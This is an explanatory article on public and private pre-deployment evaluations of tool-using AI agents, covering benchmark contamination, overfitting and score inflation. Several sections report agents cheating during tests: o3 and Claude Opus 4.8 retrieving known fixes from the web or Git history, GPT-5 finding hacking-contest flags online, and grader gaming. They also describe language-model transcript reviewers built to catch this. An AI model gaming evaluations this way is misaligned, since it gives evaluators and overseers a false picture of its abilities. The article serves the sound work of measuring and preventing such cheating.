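# Public and private pre-deployment evaluations of AI agents that use tools

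## What an agent evaluation consists of, and which parts can be kept private

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and acts again until it finishes a task or reaches a set limit. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent a task, such as repairing software or breaking into a simulated network, and checks whether the agent completed it. Developers and some governments and independent organizations run these tests before a model's release to find out what the model can do and what harm it could cause.

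Some tests are public, so anyone can download the tasks and run them. Evaluators keep other tests private. Outsiders can repeat a public test and look for mistakes in it, but developers can also train on it, knowingly or not, and an agent with internet access may find the answers. Keeping a test private makes both the training and the finding of answers harder, but it also means that outsiders can't check the score.

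The US government's evaluator, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), belongs to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its earlier publications carry the old name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models in fields that include cyber security, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behavior, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent organization that tests how well models do software development and AI research.

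### One coding task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, uses an invented coding task to show how the parts of an evaluation fit together. The agent has to fix a login system that lets users in when the password field is empty.

The evaluation starts with the instruction, a few lines of text that describe the fault. Small omissions in the instruction can spoil a result. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel, found that a capable agent can fail if a task asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script in one particular place. Readers can spot that kind of mistake when the instruction is public, but an evaluator who keeps it private has to find the mistakes alone.

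The agent also needs an environment to work in. In this example, it is a copy of the login system's code on a machine where the agent can safely change files. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark, takes its environments from real Python projects, each with a bug that the project's programmers later fixed. Readers can download these files. A private evaluator doesn't release its files, but if it took the code from an open-source project, that code, and perhaps the fix, is still on the internet.

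In Anthropic's example, the agent has three tools, which let it read files, edit files and run tests. Many evaluations provide more. For instance, when CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, it gave agents internet access so that they could install software the tasks needed. A public benchmark's code shows which tools it supplies. A private evaluator could withhold the list of tools, but has less reason to, since the list doesn't reveal the tasks.

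The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program that connects the model to its tools. It passes the instruction to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results and stores whatever the model needs to remember. A model can't edit a file on its own, so every agent score measures the model and scaffold together. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, hides many of its tasks but publishes the program that runs them, under the policy in its *ARC Prize Verified*. A company that tests its own product may do the reverse and run public tasks on a scaffold that outsiders can't inspect.

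The budget caps the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), time, money, turns or attempts that the agent may use. The ARC Prize Foundation spends at most $10,000 on a run and lists each model's token limits in a public file. Anthropic's login example counts turns, tool calls and tokens without capping them, while its customer support example allows at most ten turns. Anyone who runs a published task can choose a different budget, and a private evaluator may not state its budget at all. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, recommends common expectations for each benchmark about what agents may and may not use, so that results from different evaluators are easier to compare.

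While the agent works, the evaluation software records a transcript: the instruction, the model's text, each tool call and each result. For the login task, it would show whether the agent traced the fault or found a repair by chance. Anyone who runs a public benchmark can read and publish the transcripts of their own runs, but a private evaluator can't publish a full transcript without revealing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* prints short quotations from models instead, and AISI's staff review the transcripts by hand. Even the evaluator may not have the whole transcript. AISI didn't have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

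Then the grader decides whether the agent succeeded. In the login task, two tests try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and the system must reject both. For illustration, Anthropic adds more checks, including a second language model that rates the code against written criteria and a check that the security log recorded the blocked login. Grading the final state of the environment is safer than trusting the agent's closing message, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. On a fully public benchmark, anyone can read the tests, including developers who are training a model and sometimes the agent itself. A private evaluator hides both the tests and the tasks.

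The last part of an evaluation is the score, which depends on the rule for repeated attempts because an agent's behavior can vary between attempts. If an agent repairs the login system in 75 percent of its attempts and gets three tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Evaluators call the first figure pass^k and the second pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Readers of a public test can run the agent again and calculate either figure, but readers of a private test have only the figure that the evaluator chose to publish.

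### Degrees of secrecy

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish test content from test design. Content consists of the tasks, the answers, the rule for marking an answer right and the method for combining the marks into a score. Design consists of what the evaluator means to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

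An evaluator can hide the content and still publish much about the design, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, or it can hide both. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the design, outsiders can't judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

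Evaluators can choose how much of an evaluation's content to keep private. They can publish everything, as with SWE-bench Verified, or publish the tasks and keep the answers private. For the login task, the code and the instruction would be public, but the two test programs would stay on the evaluator's server, and entrants would submit their repairs for marking. This stops entrants from copying the answer key, though they can still solve the tasks themselves and train a model on the solutions.

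Semi-private tasks exist because many commercial models run only on their developers' servers. To test one, an evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to keep them. The ARC Prize Foundation requires every provider it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, but it calls its task set semi-private because it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

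A fully private set avoids that exposure. The foundation keeps one for its prize competition and restricts access to a few trusted parties. The public repository of *ARC-AGI-2* describes the set as meant for self-contained models, which don't have to send the tasks to an outside company. (ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 take an answer from a model without tools, so they aren't agent tests in the full sense. ARC-AGI-3, in which the model plays interactive games, comes much closer.)

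A single benchmark can also include both public and private tasks. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack a server through a known software flaw, and CAISI's own version combines some of the public tasks with private ones.

### Secret tests and special access

People often call an evaluation private when they mean that the tester had access to the model before its public release. Evaluations run before release and those run after it both use secret tasks in some cases and public tasks in others.

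A researcher may run the public ARC-AGI tasks on a model that anyone can use and post the result on the foundation's Community Leaderboard. Nothing about this is secret, and the researcher has no special access.

When a developer runs SWE-bench Verified on its next model before launch, the tasks are still public. If they were in the model's training data, testing early does not correct for that.

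CAISI did the opposite with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a software engineering evaluation that it keeps unpublished, and on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's technical report had included neither, and CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them based on the results. A developer would find it hard to train for such a test, but the test comes after the release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

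The ARC Prize Foundation combines secret tasks with early access when it runs its semi-private set on an unreleased model. Its policy is to publish the result no later than 30 days after the model's public release. In May 2026 the US government's CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before the public can use them, in classified settings if necessary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

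Besides early access, some testers get access to models with fewer safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. AISI, as a trusted tester, can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. A tester who can't do this would partly be measuring the filters. But as AISI notes about its own set-up, a result obtained with the filters off describes a system that the public never gets.

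### How a score can mislead

Training contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. The model may then recall a fix instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified is exposed to this risk because its bugs and their fixes were public long before anyone used them as a test.

Solution contamination happens during the test, when the agent finds the solution online or in files left in the environment. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded newer code from GitHub that showed how programmers had fixed the bug o3 was supposed to repair.

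Grader gaming means earning a high score by exploiting a gap in the grader instead of doing the task. For example, an agent could make the login system reject only the two inputs that the test programs try, so that it would still accept a password made of spaces.

Overfitting is a broader term for a test score rising more than the ability the test is meant to measure. It can happen without cheating, since a developer may overfit to SWE-bench by trying many versions of a scaffold and keeping the one with the best score.

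CAISI groups solution contamination and grader gaming together as evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman define this as a case where a model "exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the evaluator implemented it, and solves the task in a way that invalidates the measurement. Training contamination falls outside the definition because it happens before the test begins and doesn't require the agent to exploit anything.

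NIST's *Background* to the same research counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended, whether the prompt forbade the solution, or whether the model could have known it was unwanted. AISI puts more weight on scope and rules. It counts an action as cheating if the action is out of scope or explicitly disallowed and the model takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. AISI also reports how often models attempt to cheat, while Hamin and Edelman's rates cover only successful cheating. Because of these differences, the two institutes' percentages can't be compared.

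## How training and tuning overfit published tasks

A system can overfit a public benchmark in four main ways. The tasks and their solutions can enter a model's training data. Developers can train on other tasks that closely resemble the published ones. They can adjust prompts and scaffolds until the system does well on the published tasks, and they can test many versions of a system and report the best score. All of this can happen during ordinary work done in good faith, although a dishonest developer could also do any of it on purpose.

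### Solutions in the training data

Developers train language models on code and text from much of the public internet. A developer who collects Python code will probably also collect the 12 projects behind SWE-bench, discussions of their bugs, and the fixes, even without knowing that the benchmark exists. Publishing the benchmark adds more copies of this material. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published tasks, reference solutions and tests can end up in training corpora, search systems, fine-tuning sets and prompt libraries.

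OpenAI looked for this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. In 2024, software experts reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three experts assigned to each, and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

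The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that this parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1.

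OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test automatically whether three other models had memorized fixes: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in the benchmark, GPT-5 had the ID, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the other model's standing instructions and the opening words of that model's answer to elicit details of the task. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. Because GPT-5's questions could have revealed the solution, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI staff read the examples that went into the post.

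All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Given a task ID and part of one sentence as a hint, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that Django's programmers had added. The hint mentioned a missing username, so a good programmer could have guessed half of that condition, but the other half concerned a missing password, which the hint left out. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled, word for word, a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description, the corrected line of code and its line numbers from only a task ID.

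OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It also says models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen. It gives no figures for this and didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the size of the effect on scores is unclear. A model that can recite a fix under 15 turns of questioning may fail to use it when working on the task normally.

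### Faulty tests that reward memory

OpenAI's audit also examined the graders. OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

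In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, the tests for a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the instruction, so a correct repair that calls its function something else will fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instruction. One such task comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs at once. The instruction describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

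The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that about 82 tasks are faulty, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are all sound and nobody can pass the 82 without knowing the hidden details, a perfect programmer with no memory of the original fixes would score about 83.6 percent. The best models were already at 80.9 percent. Close to that ceiling, a model gains more from remembering the name Pylint's programmers gave their function than from programming better.

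OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. Its probe had found less contamination in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI retracted the advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after reviewers judged that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken despite the lower contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired set of 642 tasks. To produce it, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether suspected faults were real.

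OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open-source models, so OpenAI may benefit from retiring it. That is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though OpenAI's own models were among those that reproduced the fixes from memory.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

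In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. Without seeing the project, the best models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time. They may have reasoned out some of these answers, since a bug report can mention the part of the program that failed. Some reports even include the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 repairs on the original SWE-bench, in which 32.67 percent of the bug reports contained the complete solution. Liang and colleagues also found that models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark, a result summarized in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) that memory explains better than reasoning does.

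Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested both recall and its effect on scores. For the recall test, experts split each task description into small pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from broadest to most specific. The model couldn't see the project, the fix or the tests. The experts looked for correct details they hadn't yet revealed, and for every model they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For more than 18 percent, the model recalled part of the actual fix or the tests.

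Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to test whether this familiarity raised scores. Their software rewords the bug report, renames files and functions, reorders the code within files and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example. The software then translates the agent's repair back into the original names before the usual tests run. An agent that understands the code should do nearly as well on the disguised projects.

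| Model | Tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.27% | 17.27% |

Misleading names could slow anyone down, including a human programmer who had never seen the project. Chen and colleagues answer this objection with the last row of the table, which shows that the disguise made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's score on tasks created after the model's release. That comparison is weak on its own because GPT-5.4-mini solved only about 19 of the 110 newer tasks. It had lost roughly a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and the same loss on the newer ones would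 be about five tasks, few enough for chance to hide. The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76 percent more actions on the old tasks and only 8 percent more on the new ones, as if it had removed knowledge that the model had only for the old tasks.

Rewording the bug reports lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. So the models seem to depend less on the wording of the benchmark than on their knowledge of famous projects. A model that knows Django well would help a programmer who works on it every day, but a company with its own private code would not get that benefit and would be wrong to expect the published score.

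Agents tested on old, public bugs don't always show clear signs of memorization. *DDBench* (2026) tests agents on fixed bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. The paper compares 204 successful repairs with the original fixes. Forty-four had no line in common with the original, and most of the others matched it only in part. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorization but notes that this comparison can't rule it out. Perhaps the amount of exposure matters, since Django's code and SWE-bench's tasks have many more copies online than an obscure database bug.

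### Canary strings and requests not to train

Evaluators who publish tasks can ask developers not to train on them. To help developers comply, an evaluator can put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. The string also provides a rough check for whether a model trained on the benchmark, because a model that can complete it from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

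METR has published some of its tasks and asks developers not to train on them. *TensorBench* (2026), a public coding benchmark, also says that nobody should deliberately include its materials in training data. After its audit, OpenAI advised putting published tasks behind passwords and filtering strictly for canary strings.

Canary strings work only if developers cooperate. A string doesn't stop a program from copying the file, and a developer who wants the tasks can remove it in seconds. Even a willing developer will miss some copies. For example, a filter that looks for the string won't catch a blog post that explains a METR task without including it. Adding a string to SWE-bench can't protect the repairs, because they were already public. A developer can also train on new tasks of the same kind without using any of the protected files.

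### Training on tasks that resemble the test

Reinforcement learning improves coding models by having them attempt tasks, checking the results with a program, and making successful behavior more likely. This requires many tasks with automatic tests, and SWE-bench is an obvious template for them. *MemGym* (2026) describes SWE-Gym, which offers 2,438 Python training tasks with working environments, tests and published records of agents' attempts. A developer can train on all of these tasks without using any from SWE-bench.

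Developers have a good reason to train agents in such environments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, says that this training teaches agents to explore and plan as well as to write code. Those skills are useful outside the benchmark. But the agent also learns the format of these tests: a Python project, a single bug report and a hidden set of tests. If its score on such tasks rises by 20 points and its performance on other programming work rises by only 5, the benchmark overstates the progress, even though the developer has followed every rule.

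*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena, the organization behind the website, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the result is still relevant to fixed public benchmarks, which typically have a similar set-up.

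Developers may not need example tasks to overfit an evaluation. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, makes this argument about METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, according to the post. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection whose paper briefly describes every task in order of length. Many of those between one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning projects.

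A developer who wanted a longer horizon could read the list, buy or generate similar tasks and train on them. With 14 tasks, each additional success raises the success rate in that range by about 7 points. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks that take two to four hours. The author believes that most of those six were cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have avoided training for such contests because the same skills help attackers.

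According to the post, companies have their own reasons to improve their models at cybersecurity and machine learning, so the time horizon may rise faster than ability at other work. The post doesn't claim that any company has trained for METR's test. A METR employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the exponential trend in time horizons also appears with other curves. This answers the post's doubts about METR's statistics but not its argument about training. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into the time horizon.

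### A model of developers who know the test

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes the same problem mathematically. The paper assumes a full set of tasks that matter to society, each weighted by importance, and an evaluator who knows only some of them. The developer sees the evaluation's rules, then builds the model that will score best.

Suppose society values two skills equally, a model has strengths *a* and *b* in them, and limited resources require *a*² + *b*² = 1. If the published test measures only the first skill, a developer who puts everything into it gets *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, for an average strength of 0.5. An even split would give about 0.71 for each skill, which raises the average but lowers the test score. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator doesn't know every important task, no fixed and published selection of tasks can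 guarantee the best result for society. Removing all test tasks from the training data doesn't help, because the developer is responding to the kind of task, not copying answers.

Their remedy is for the evaluator to draw tasks at random from a set that it doesn't reveal. The developer then has to train for everything it thinks might appear. If it picks the model with the best expected score, society's loss is at most

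4*B* × TV(μ, π),

where *B* is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on a task, μ is the true importance of the tasks, π is the developer's belief about which tasks the evaluator will use, and TV measures how far apart μ and π are, from 0 to 1. When the developer's guess matches what society needs, the loss is zero. When the developer correctly guesses that the secret test is narrow, secrecy achieves very little.

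Repeated testing weakens the remedy because the developer sees some tasks each time. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks per round from a collection of *N*, the limit on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the fraction reaches one half after 40 rounds. Revealing one task per round would delay this to 400 rounds, but a score based on a single task is mostly noise. In the model, the evaluator solves this problem by continuing to find neglected skills and add tasks for them.

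Truong and colleagues tried the model on simulated developers, with a pool of 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Results were worst when evaluators revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, as most public benchmarks do. However, MMLU-Pro doesn't test agents, and the model assumes that improving one skill always weakens another. Real developers can often improve several at once by spending more on training, so the model is better at showing the direction of the incentive than the size of the damage.

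### Tuning prompts and scaffolds on the test tasks

A team that builds a coding agent runs it on SWE-bench Verified, reads the transcripts of failed runs and changes the scaffold. The team might add an instruction to run the project's own tests before finishing, which would help on almost any project. It might also add advice about how Django organizes its files, which helps mainly because some of the tasks come from Django. Both changes raise the score, and the team can't tell from the score alone which one will help its customers. A careful team tunes on some tasks and reports the result on others, but nobody outside the team can confirm that it did.

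In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions where entrants submit answers and see their score on a hidden test set. They showed that an entrant can raise their score without learning anything about the task by submitting random answers, keeping the submissions that score above 50 percent, and combining them by majority vote. If an entrant made 200 random submissions on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about 100 would score above 50 percent, and their majority vote would score about 60 percent on those questions but still 50 percent on new ones.

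Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less to entrants. It shows a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so entrants learn nothing from small, lucky gains. With *n* test questions and *k* submissions, the error of the best published score stays on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Because *k* appears only inside the logarithm, even thousands of submissions have a limited effect on this error.

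*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar idea to data analysis in general. The analyst works freely with one set of data and can query a second set only through a program. If both sets give nearly the same answer, the program returns the one from the first set, which the analyst could already see. Otherwise, it returns the answer from the second set with random noise added. In a test on data with no real pattern, ordinary reuse of the second set made a method with 50 percent accuracy appear more than 60 percent accurate, but using the program prevented this.

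Neither method can protect a fully public benchmark. Both limit what the developer learns from each attempt, so they are useful only when someone else holds the tasks and controls the feedback. With SWE-bench Verified, the developer has the tasks and the tests and can run them as often as it likes.

### Reporting the best of many variants

Even a team that never reads a transcript can inflate its score by testing several variants and reporting the best. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and the benchmark has *n* independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 70 percent and 500 tasks, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so the agent will often score 68 or 72 percent by chance.

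Suppose that a team tests 20 variants, all with a true rate of 70 percent and with independent errors. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 73.8 percent, an overstatement of 3.8 points, although it's no better than the others. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points and the overstatement is about 8.6. For comparison, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 6 points in six months.

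These figures are too high for most real cases, because the variants are all tested on the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to suit the underlying model, all 20 scores are too high by a similar amount, which doesn't affect which variant scores highest. Choosing the best score adds overstatement only through the part of the error that differs between variants. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to 1.9 points with 500 tasks and 4.3 with 100.

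Choosing the best variant is normal engineering. Singh and colleagues note that developers usually finish with several candidates that are good at different things and have to pick one. But it is a mistake to report the chosen variant's score as if it were the only one tried, and readers can't correct for the selection unless the developer states how many variants it tried.

The best-documented dispute about the practice concerns Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored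 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but the experiment was designed to show that a developer can gain from this noise by picking the higher of two scores. Arena has a stronger case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena says the result follows from a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

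Arena also points out that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so a lucky early score matters less over time. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. SWE-bench Verified has no equivalent to these new votes. A team can rerun the winning variant to remove the luck of a single run, but only on the same 500 tasks that helped it win.

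## How agents find the answers during a test

A model without tools has only its training and the question to work from, but an agent with tools can look up answers published after its training ended. Suppose programmers fix a bug in March and an evaluator turns that bug into a task in April. A model that finished training in January won't have seen the fix in training, but if it has a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) and an internet connection, it can download the project's current code and read the fix. New tasks therefore protect against training contamination but not against solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer during the test.

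Besides the web, the answer can come from files left in the environment or from the scaffold itself.

### The open web and leftover files

The web has fixes for old bugs and walkthroughs of hacking contests, which competitors often post afterwards. Some websites host the benchmarks themselves, including the answers. CAISI reports that Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, caught models looking up benchmark answers on such sites. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. CAISI doesn't give the share of questions behind that figure, so it can't be compared directly with the coding results below.

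Some searches are harder to judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes downloading a finished fix from searching for an exact error message or the title of a bug report. Programmers routinely search for error messages, but when the bug is public, the search may lead directly to the fix.

Of the files left in an environment, the project's version history is the most likely to contain the answer. Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, and a program called Git stores the commits in a hidden folder. To build a task, an evaluator usually copies the whole project and resets it to the commit just before the fix. The visible files return to their old state, but the later commits stay in the hidden folder, where a single command can list them. Deleting the branches and tags that point to those commits doesn't erase them. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that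 Git keeps the commits until a clean-up removes them, and an agent that knows Git well can still find them.

Other leftovers are harder to anticipate. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to one hacking challenge in a configuration file included by accident. At Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, an agent had to fix an old bug in jq, a data-processing program. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug in a newer copy of jq that was also installed on the test machine, it concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

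### CAISI's audit of its own tests

CAISI had run too many tests for its staff to read every transcript, so it built a tool that uses language models as reviewers, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It returns any categories that apply, its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. Three models review each transcript, and CAISI's published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case in which the cheating seemed to have succeeded.

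According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, showing the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. Without it, they often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking challenges, because organizers hide the answers to those challenges in many ways.

Cybench, one of the benchmarks that CAISI audited, contains 40 challenges from past hacking contests. The agent has to break into a system or investigate files to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found four cases in which a model solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded walkthroughs and searched them for "HTB", the letters that begin flags from the contest that the challenge came from. CAISI found no such case among the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's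 R1.

CAISI examined one run by each of five models on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Only o3 used newer code to produce a successful repair, and it did so twice. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in the version history, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the actual fix for its task.

CAISI gives the rates as 0.3 percent of Cybench transcripts and 0.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, and labels both as lower bounds. Human checks remove false alarms, but they can't recover a case that the reviewers missed. The rates also leave out failed attempts, which CAISI believes are much more common. (The highest rate in the audit, 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench, comes from grader gaming, not from looking up answers.)

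Another audit supports the view that CAISI's rates are too low. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent, which they say is about four times earlier estimates. But their percentage covers only successful runs, while CAISI's also includes failed runs in the total, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the difference.

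CAISI's results also cover models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor, o3. CAISI warned that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

### How much retrieval raises a score

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a much higher rate for a newer model. Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent read each transcript, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix. Opus 4.8 had done so in 63 percent of its successful runs. In 57 percent of the transcripts, it found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9 percent it took the fix from the version history.

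Cursor then reran the tests with both routes restricted. Its stricter scaffold replaces the version history with a single commit while the agent works, and blocks internet access except to approved package registries, the sites from which programmers install software. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Restricted | Fall in points |
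|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

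The restrictions change the ranking as well as the scores. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and almost 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard test, but lower than both in the restricted test.

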